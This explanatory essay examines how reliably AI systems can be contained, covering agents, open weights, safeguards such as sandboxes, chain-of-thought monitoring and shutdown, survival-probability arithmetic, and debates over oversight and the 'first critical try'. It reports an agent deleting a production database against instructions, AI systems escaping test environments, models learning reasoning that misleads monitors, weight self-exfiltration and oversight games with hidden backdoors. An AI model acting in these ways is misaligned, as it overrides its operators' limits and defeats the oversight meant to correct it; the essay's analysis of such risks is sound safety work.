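# How reliably society can contain dangerous AI systems, and whether a containment failure would be catastrophic

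## What does it mean to contain a dangerous AI system?

Containing an AI system means keeping its actions and its copies within limits that people have set, and being able to stop it. The limits may be tight (a program may read only the files in one folder) or loose (a customer-service program may pay refunds up to a certain sum). A containment failure is any event in which an AI system acts or spreads beyond its limits, whatever the harm, from opening a forbidden file and doing nothing with it to shutting down a power grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for emergency response, uses "containment" more narrowly to mean halting an incident already under way by acting on the computers, networks and power supply that the AI system needs.

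People who work on AI disagree about how reliable containment has to be. Some argue that safeguards on powerful AI must work almost every time, because a single failure could be irreversible. Others answer that failures vary in severity, that people can catch them, and that developers can learn from minor failures how to prevent worse ones.

### Agents and what they can do

Most of the worry concerns AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent receives a goal and works towards it through many steps, creating files, acting on the web or handing parts of the job to other agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, add that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". While a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, an agent can take harmful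 actions. One coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, cite that case as a mild example of people failing to direct an AI system reliably.

Agents have become much more capable during 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest horizon on software tasks at about five hours at the start of the year and about twelve hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) one model later. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish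 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the early and late figures are not exactly comparable.

The same models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This is only partly reassuring for containment, because getting into a computer system has a clear test of success, and agents are good at that sort of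 task.

### Why a copy is hard to recall

A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. Almost everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but they can be copied as easily as any other large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

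A company that keeps a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers can repair the model for every user at once, or withdraw it. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, the developer can no longer do either. Websites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders casual users, but copies on private machines remain, and their owners can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available for download fairly soon afterwards.

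Thieves could also put a model's weights beyond its developer's reach. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. An AI system that copied its own weights to an outside computer would also put them beyond the developer's reach.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

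An AI system that does what its user asks can be dangerous if the user wants to do harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recall Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They fear that AI could give such a group the expertise to make a far deadlier weapon.

An AI system can also be dangerous because it acts against its developers' intentions. Training may have given it a goal that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment, or it may malfunction. As the lost database shows, a malfunction can do harm without any malice. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive advanced AI, names misuse by terrorists and rogue misaligned AI as two of the most salient routes to disaster. The two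 can combine if someone deliberately releases an agent that nobody controls.

The difference between misuse and misalignment matters because safeguards against one can be useless against the other. Software that blocks harmful requests will not stop an agent that misbehaves during a harmless task. Cutting a model off from the internet during training may contain it if it is misaligned, but won't stop customers from misusing the finished product.

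### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any technical or institutional measure that people adopt to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm from an AI system. Safeguards act roughly in order from the model outwards, although laws apply at every stage.

Developers begin by training the model to behave well. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model trained this way will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb. But the method rewards what raters approve of, which is not quite the same as good behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues warn that too much of this training can make models flatter or deceive. Determined users also get past the refusals. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models violate their companies' policies.

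Isolation limits what a model can affect, regardless of what it learned in training. A sandbox, for example, is a computing environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, because without outside access it cannot do most of the work that customers would pay for. And isolation can fail, as it did in 2026 when AI systems got out of their test environments. After one such incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported.

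Developers therefore also monitor their models. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a second program can scan this text for signs of deceit. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. The chain of thought is useful but unreliable evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

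Monitoring is of little use unless someone can respond to an alarm by shutting the system down. OpenAI has a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic shutdowns for accidents, modeled on trading halts in a falling stock market and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Shutdown works only on machines that the people in charge control, so it can't stop a copy running somewhere else. Cappelen and colleagues call detection and shutdown together "oversight", meaning the ability to reliably detect and disable AI systems that would do great harm.

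Rules on who may build or use AI apply even to companies that would not take these steps by choice. California's Senate Bill 53, which Stix and colleagues describe, requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. That term has several definitions, but it usually means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. On a smaller scale, a company applies such a rule when it closes the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with crimes.

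Society's own defences remain if every safeguard closer to the model fails. A hospital that has rehearsed for a cyberattack can disconnect infected machines, switch to paper records and restore its data from backups, whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. Bengio and colleagues consider plans for responding to cyberattacks fairly mature, but they find most other societal defences uneven and largely untested.

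Since every one of these measures has known weaknesses, developers use several at once, a strategy called defence in depth.

### How often, and how bad

How often containment fails and how much harm a failure does are separate questions. Multiplying the failure rate by the harm per failure gives the expected harm, which is the average per year over many years. Suppose system A has a 50% chance per year of a containment failure that would cost $2 million. Its expected harm is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million a year. System B has only a 0.1% chance per year of failing, but its failure would cost $100 billion. Its expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year, which is 100 times A's even though B fails 500 times less often.

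B's owners could reduce its risk to A's level either by making failure 100 times rarer, at one chance in 100,000 per year, or by limiting the damage from a failure to $1 billion. Training and isolation mostly make failures rarer, while shutdown and society's defences mostly limit the damage. Someone who thinks failures are bound to happen will therefore spend more on shutdown and recovery than someone who thinks one failure would end everything.

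Harm from a containment failure can fall anywhere on a long scale:

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach without harm | The system exceeds its limits and nobody suffers for it | An agent opens a forbidden file |
| Limited harm | Damage stays below about $1.4 billion and 50 deaths | An agent deletes a company's database |
| Major disaster | Damage or deaths exceed those figures but fall short of a catastrophe | A long blackout across several regions |
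| Catastrophe | Millions of people die, or comparable harm occurs | An engineered pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or permanently loses the ability to decide its own future | Human extinction |

The boundaries are conventions. A 2011 United States government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation to get $1.4 billion. The 50-death figure comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines a "systemic risk" as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The row for major disasters runs from 50 deaths to a million, a 20,000-fold range.

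The top of the scale is harder to define. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Cappelen and colleagues include near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but they exclude one in which AI systems hold political power and still allow people much freedom in their private lives. The definition in the table would include that world if the arrangement were permanent.

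Published scenarios cluster towards the severe end. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI systems escaping human control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. This clustering reflects what authors choose to write about more than what is likely. Stix and colleagues also wanted to measure how hard each scenario would be to stop, which they call persistence, but they lacked the data and used the cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Their chart therefore cannot show a failure that does enormous damage but ends within an hour, or a minor one that nobody can stop.

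## Must safeguards work almost every time?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight, which means detecting and disabling dangerous AI systems, is unlikely to protect humanity from powerful AI for thousands of years. Their reasons are that safeguards depend on people and devices that sometimes fail, that small risks add up over long periods, and that the level of danger will sometimes exceed the level of safety even if safety is higher on average.

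The arithmetic behind this argument is sound. Whether it leads to a gloomy conclusion depends mostly on whether the yearly risk stays level, rises or falls.

### Fallible people and devices

Cappelen and colleagues call the dependence of safeguards on fallible parts "bottlenecking". A government might require a human to approve whatever an AI system does with a powerful weapon, but the human may fail to notice an attack or to stop it. A shutdown switch may not work when an operator presses it. Regulators can write bad rules, and programmers can make mistakes in the code that monitors an AI system. A lie detector for AI (a program that looks inside a model for signs that it is stating things it does not believe) can misread what it finds. An earlier paper, *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024), uses the same considerations to argue that safety measures can backfire. It goes further,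 claiming that there is a realistic cap on how reliable these people and devices can get.

Almost everyone agrees that each safeguard has some failure rate, but the risk of disaster also depends on how often the safeguard is needed. Suppose a shutdown switch fails once in every 1,000 times that someone needs it. If one dangerous system appears every year, the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1%. If one appears every 20 years, the yearly risk is 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 0.005%. Bottlenecking is a good reason to think that the yearly risk will stay above zero, but it is little help in estimating how large the risk will be.

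### How small risks add up

How far above matters a great deal over thousands of years. Let p be the chance per year that AI destroys humanity, and suppose that p stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through N years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times:

chance of surviving N years = (1 − p)^N

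With a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A 95% chance would require a yearly risk of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. This calculation covers only failures that humanity would not survive, and whether any AI failure would be that severe is a separate question.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
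| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Cappelen and colleagues call the resulting demand for near-perfect safety the "perfection barrier". For comparison, United States regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 0.01% per year, according to Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The 1,000-year standard would therefore limit the yearly risk of human extinction from all the world's AI to half the permitted risk of core damage at one reactor. Humanity already lives with some much smaller extinction risks, but nobody had to engineer them to be that low. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes carry a yearly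 extinction risk below one in 870,000.

The same arithmetic may describe how AI agents fail at long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Under this model, even a small risk per minute makes high reliability hard to reach on long tasks. The essay derives that an agent can do tasks with 80% reliability only if they are about a third as long as the tasks it completes half the time. Extending the calculation to 99% reliability shortens the tasks to about one seventieth of that length. An agent that succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

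Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a different reason for a perfection barrier, based on precision instead of time. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. They argue that destruction doesn't need such precision, because any careless use of great power does a lot of damage. If they are right, each further cut in the risk is harder to achieve than the one before, while the danger grows without anyone needing to be precise.

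*AI Survival Stories* adds that the risk may rise over time, because AI systems keep getting more powerful and old safeguards may not work on new systems. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and grows by 5% of itself each year, humanity's chance of survival drops to one half after about 120 years. At a constant 0.01%, that would take nearly 7,000 years.

### When danger gets ahead of safety

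More capable AI could also make AI safer, by finding flaws in other systems or watching them around the clock. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this might keep safety ahead most of the time. But they worry that new abilities will occasionally arrive before anyone knows how to control them, a problem they call equilibrium fluctuation. Over a long enough period, the risk from these lapses would add up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare the situation to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse is enough for disaster, and a later lapse does more damage.

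Suppose AI poses no risk in nine years out of ten and a 1% risk in the tenth. Over 1,000 years there are 100 dangerous years, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99^100, again about 37%. The 900 safe years don't change that result, so people who judged the danger by an ordinary year would badly underestimate it.

Even if safety leads danger on average, whether danger keeps overtaking it depends on whether the lead tends to grow. Imagine that safety starts ten steps ahead and that its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If both changes are equally likely, the lead is certain to vanish eventually. If the lead has a 55% chance of growing each year, the chance that it ever vanishes is only (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%. At 60%, it is under 2%. Danger will overtake safety repeatedly if the lead is steady but subject to shocks, and may never do so if the lead tends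 to widen. Cappelen and colleagues need something like the steady lead, but they offer no strong reason to expect it beyond the observation that new abilities keep appearing.

In experiments by Engels and colleagues, greater ability did not consistently favour the system being overseen over its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one model, the guard, tries to catch or stop another. In Debate, the guard judges which of two arguing models is right, and in Wargames it tries to prevent a role-played escape. More capable models made better guards in both games, while more capable opponents did about as well as weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, where the guard has to spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program, extra ability helped the attacker more. In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, it helped the guards more.

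The absolute success rates were poor, however. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that a chain of guards would succeed, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next guard. They set the final opponent 400 points above the first guard on a rating scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. The estimated chance that the whole chain would succeed was 52% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A role-played escape is very different from a real one, and the models are now old. Still, a method with these success rates could not by itself bring the yearly risk close to 0.005%.

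### If the yearly risk falls

The table above makes long survival look nearly hopeless unless the risk is tiny from the start. That is because it holds the risk constant. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, a mathematical paper about how anything from a computer file to a civilization might last for ever, works out what happens when the risk shrinks. Suppose the chance of surviving the first year is s, and that the risk in each later year is b times the risk in the year before, with b less than 1. For small risks, the chance of surviving for ever is then very close to

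s^(1/(1 − b))

The exponent is the number of years at the starting risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If the risk starts at 1% a year and each year's risk is 95% of the previous year's, then s = 0.99 and b = 0.95, and the exponent is 1/0.05, or 20. Since 0.99^20 is about 0.82, humanity has roughly an 82% chance of surviving forever. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving even 1,000 years would be one in 23,000.

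How fast the yearly risk falls matters as much as where it starts. If the 1% risk falls by only 1% of itself each year, the whole future is as dangerous as 100 years at the starting risk, and the chance of surviving it is 37%. For a 95% chance of survival, the risk would have to fall by about a fifth each year, or start at about 0.26% and fall by 5% of itself each year.

Some patterns of falling risk still make extinction certain eventually, though it can take a very long time. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so humanity cannot survive forever. Yet it would have a 93% chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, which is better than in the example with 82%, and its chance would not drop to one half for more than 10^29 years. Whether humanity can survive forever is therefore a poor guide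 to its chances over the next few thousand years.

A constant risk is more serious than one that keeps falling. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on hard drives, each with a 50% chance of failing every year, and adds one drive a year. Because the number of copies keeps growing, the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a small fixed chance each year that something destroys all the drives at once, the chance of lasting for ever falls to zero. In the AI case, the fallible people and devices might create a similar fixed risk. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% of itself each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 82%. Adding a fixed risk of 0.01% a year lowers that to about 74%, and adding one of 0.1% lowers it to 30%. The case against oversight is therefore strongest if there is a limit to how reliable safeguards can be, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne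 assert this limit without measuring it.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, in general, a civilization can survive indefinitely only if its cumulative risk is finite. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate, or the risk at each moment, added up over all time. Keeping it finite requires the civilization to keep getting safer. If the hazard rate is high today, the only hope of a long future is that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people mostly assert this hope without defending it.

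Their own defence is that a society becomes willing to give up more for safety as it grows richer, because it gains less from each extra bit of consumption and has more to lose. In their model, the risk first rises with new technology and then falls. Stopping progress does not help if existing technology already carries some risk, because a constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

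This shows only that the risk could fall. The model assumes a single planner who weighs consumption against survival and then sets policy for everyone, whereas AI companies and governments compete with one another and no one sets policy for all of them. The model's answer about speed is also less clear when the danger comes from developing each new technology rather than from living with existing ones. Cappelen and colleagues have both kinds of danger in mind, since they think every increase in AI's power creates new risks.

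### Independence and the horizon

The formula (1 − p)^N assumes that the years are independent, but a method of oversight that works this year will probably work next year too. Suppose there is an even chance that the method is sound and the risk is zero, and an even chance that it has a flaw that creates a risk of 0.2% a year. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is now half of 100% plus half of 13.5%, or 57%, compared with 37% if the years were independent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they write that small risks accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated. They expect many AI systems in different places, under different methods of oversight, and call these events "somewhat independent", but the chance of survival depends a good deal on how independent they are.

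Correlation between safeguards has the opposite effect. If two safeguards tend to fail together, having both protects people less than their separate failure rates would suggest. Someone who assumes independence throughout will overestimate both the risk over many years and the protection from combining safeguards.

The argument depends even more on its horizon of thousands of years than on its assumption of independence. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods. They could, but they would be much weaker, because a 95% chance of surviving 100 years allows a yearly risk of about 0.05%, ten times what the same chance of surviving 1,000 years allows. Nobody can predict much about the institutions or technology of the year 5000,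 so an estimate that holds the risk constant until then is more a thought experiment than a forecast.

Oversight may also not have to last that long. Cappelen and colleagues define it to exclude the other ways of surviving, so it has to protect humanity on its own for millennia. In practice, people might need it only until they could build AI systems whose goals were harmless. If that took 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% would leave a 95% chance that oversight lasted long enough. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that harmless goals must also hold up for thousands of years, and that fallible people have to instil them. That is a fair reply, but it concerns a different safeguard with a different failure rate.

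### The four-layer estimate

Oversight is the last of four ways Cappelen and colleagues think humanity might survive. Science might never produce AI powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau). Humanity might ban research that would lead to it (a cultural plateau). Such AI might arrive but have goals that give it no reason to destroy anyone (alignment). If all three failed, humanity would depend on oversight.

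They treat the four as layers, any one of which is enough to save humanity. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that the ban fails in that case, and continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. Each percentage in this table is the chance that a layer works if those before it have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
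|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

All the inputs are judgements, and multiplying them magnifies disagreement. The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer, so their estimated chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. Someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81% (the paper's lower figure of 24% is an arithmetic error).

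Cappelen and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has at least a 20% chance of arriving, so alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75% chance of success to keep the total risk below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing each layer make that much confidence hard to justify. In a commentary, Rory Svarc asks whether those difficulties are serious enough to make the strong optimist unreasonable. A low estimate also does not require strong optimism about every layer. Someone who is 99% sure that one layer will work and gives each of the other three even odds gets a chance of destruction of about 0.13%.

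The case against oversight has a limited effect on this estimate. If the moderate optimist became certain that oversight would fail, the chance of destruction would double, from 6.25% to 12.5%. That increase is serious because the outcome is human extinction, but the estimate depends mostly on the other layers. The perfection barrier hardly matters to someone who already expects science or a ban to keep dangerous AI from existing.

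### What the estimate leaves out

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects that the method gives only an upper bound on the chance of destruction. If humanity could survive in a way that Cappelen and colleagues did not consider, the true chance is lower than their figure. Dung's main example is a "multipolar" world, with many AI systems of roughly equal power. Any system that tried to take control might meet resistance from the others, even if few or none of them shared human goals. Dung compares this to why no human has destroyed humanity so far. No single person is able to, and large groups find it hard to cooperate on such a project. An argument that starts from the ways AI could destroy humanity gives only a lower bound, because it leaves out any route to disaster that its author overlooked. Dung therefore suggests using both methods.

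In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a fifth way to survive, which they describe as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. They also accept that their risk estimate is, in principle, an upper bound. If the moderate optimist gives this fifth layer a 20% chance of working, the estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%. If the fifth layer gets even odds, like the other four, the estimate falls to about 3%.

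They doubt that it deserves much credit, though. Aligned and misaligned systems might bargain over the world's resources and divide them, which would leave humanity with a share. But they might fight instead, and misaligned systems might be able to destroy humanity easily even with aligned ones around. Aligning a system may also make it less capable, which would leave the defenders weaker than the attackers. Dung's comparison with human beings is similarly limited, because it holds only while no single system can do the job alone.

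Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that they have missed much else. To estimate whether a friend will come to a party, someone can list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, and leaving out the unusual ones will seldom make the estimate far wrong. But that method relies on experience of many parties, and people have no experience of AI systems that could destroy humanity. Grossi (2025), in another commentary, *What are the odds?*, points out that people have been bad at foreseeing the uses of new technology. Bell Laboratories, for example, at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

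Grossi also shows why adding a layer called "other" would not solve the problem. A layer with even odds halves the moderate optimist's estimate to 3.1%. If it contained four separate ways to survive, each with even odds, the estimate would drop to 0.4%. Nobody can give the layer a sensible probability without knowing how many unknown ways to survive there are, and that number isn't known.

Grossi's other criticism raises the estimate. Many oversight methods would use AI to watch AI, which requires some AI that people can trust, so these methods fail if alignment has failed. When Grossi assumes that half of oversight's chance of success depends on such methods, that chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. A further overlap, between oversight and a ban, raises it to 10.4%. These corrections apply only to someone who chose 50% without considering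 how the failure of alignment would affect oversight, since the original method already uses the chance of success after the other layers have failed. That mistake is easy to make, and Dung's "upper bound" holds only for people who have avoided it.

### Dependence on AI

Reliability also matters for harms well short of extinction. The online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* notes that people come to depend on useful things and then suffer when those things fail, as the Irish did when blight destroyed the potato crop and the Dutch did when their dams broke. AI may end up in medicine, electricity supply, the military and the news all at once, with many systems relying on one another. The essay concludes that AI should be more reliable than any past technology has been, and that even a perfect record so far would not be enough, because AI will face situations that nobody has tested.

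Engineers often count reliability in nines, so a system with three nines works 99.9% of the time. A reader of the essay put the usual target for computer servers at about five nines, or about five minutes of failure a year. Another reader estimated that self-driving cars had reached roughly six nines, counting every bend and hazard on the road as a separate test, which is impressive for a machine that learned from data. But the formula for years also applies to uses. A system that fails once per million uses on average has a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without failing, and over a billion uses it will fail about a thousand times. At that scale no realistic number of nines will prevent all failures, so safety depends on most failures doing little harm.

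A commenter on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, had worked on large cloud systems and found that after about three nines (99.9% reliability), each further step took far more money than the last and a greater sacrifice of features and development speed. The essay itself raises a deeper problem, which is that nobody could specify exactly what an AI system that founds and runs a company should do, because its value lies in doing things its makers did not think of. Engineers who build a bridge or a space probe know exactly what it should do and in what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance before they test it. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry test track may fail most of the time in cold rain. A failure rate measured in safe tests may likewise be a poor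 guide to how often a powerful AI system would fail at large in the world.

The demand for unprecedented reliability is nevertheless too strong as a general rule. Search engines often give wrong answers, as another reader of *AI demands unprecedented reliability* remarked, yet people have made them useful. The reliability a system needs depends on what happens when it fails and whether people have a fallback. A hospital whose doctors can still diagnose patients without AI can tolerate a less reliable system than one whose doctors have forgotten how. Dependence is partly a choice, and people can reduce the harm from failures by keeping the old skills and equipment, even if they can't prevent failures from happening as often.

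## Is there a point after which one failure cannot be undone?

Old skills and equipment are a useful fallback only if people survive a failure and are still free to use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that above some level of AI capability, neither would be true. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that humanity will get only one try at building an AI system that could overpower humanity, and that the try will fail if the methods are anything like today's.

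The first half of this claim is stronger than the second. If AI ever becomes able to overpower humanity, developers will have to take a step they cannot fully test beforehand. How likely that step is to go wrong depends on facts about future AI systems that nobody knows yet.

### The one-try argument

The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument most directly in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. It has five premises and a conclusion:

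1. Below some level of capability, an AI system that turns against people cannot win, so they can study the failure, correct the system and try again.
2. Above some higher level, an AI system, or several together, could kill everyone if it chose to, and nobody would be left to correct it.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only on systems below that level, although the methods have to work on systems above it.
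4. The two situations differ in ways that affect behaviour. At the very least, a system above the level has a real chance of winning and can see that it has.
5. Methods for controlling a complicated system seldom work the first time in new conditions unless engineers understand the system very well, and nobody understands AI that well.
6. So the methods will almost certainly fail the first time that failure is fatal.

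Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Before putting a colleague called Bob in charge of the country, someone could test him as the mock dictator of a town. Good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how he would act with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or refuse him the job.

Yudkowsky had already made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, where he called the fatal step the "first critical try". He thought ordinary science could solve the safety problem given 100 years and unlimited retries. As an example, he noted that for decades most neural networks used a complicated function inside each unit that worked badly in networks with many layers, until researchers found that a far simpler function worked much better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first critical try with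 safety methods as immature as that early function.

Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that work on weaker AI teaches nothing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by a reader of Yudkowsky's later essay, accused him of equivocating between the claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try and the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments. In that essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky rejects the second claim, writing that earlier experiments help but may not help enough.

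### Good and poor advance tests

A carmaker can crash-test a new model as often as it likes. The cars it sells are almost identical to the ones it tests, and real collisions are much like the staged ones. If a test goes badly, the company loses one car and changes the design.

Satellites are harder to test. Engineers can put one in a vacuum chamber and shake it as violently as a launch would, but they can't switch off gravity, and they rarely have years to see which part wears out first. After launch, they can't retrieve it. Many satellites still work the first time, but others fail for reasons that ground tests didn't reveal.

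Yudkowsky takes his examples from space probes. In 1993 NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's knowledge of the physics and experience with earlier probes had got Mars Observer most of the way. The Viking 1 lander even had a way to recover from mistakes, since it could receive new software by radio. But in 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and after that no correction could reach the lander. A shutdown switch for AI has the same weakness, because it can correct any error except one that disables the switch.

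These cases show that projects with one try are hard, but not how hard AI is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since anyone who finds poison in it gets no chance to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real concern is that AI developers may not be able to do this. Yudkowsky also cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany got around in 1940, as a project with one try, but as a reader replied, Germany had only one try too, and its plan worked.

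### The case for more than one try

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that the book draws too sharp a line between present AI and superintelligence. AI has improved quickly but continuously, and different skills reach human level at different times. If this continues, the first system able to overpower humanity will be a somewhat stronger version of systems that people have already used, studied and repaired. The people defending against it will also have AI that is nearly as capable.

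Barak retells the story of Bob with a long series of Bobs, each a little more capable than the one before. Early Bobs do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one might run a real town and another a province. People would get no warning only if every Bob hid bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. If the Bobs are misaligned, he expects their failures to grow and become obvious well before any Bob could kill everyone. People may still see the failures and explain them away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

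A plan should also be harder to hide when many copies of a model share it. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.5% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. That figure assumes the copies slip up independently, but copies of one model reason in much the same way, so a good reason for one to keep quiet also applies to the others.

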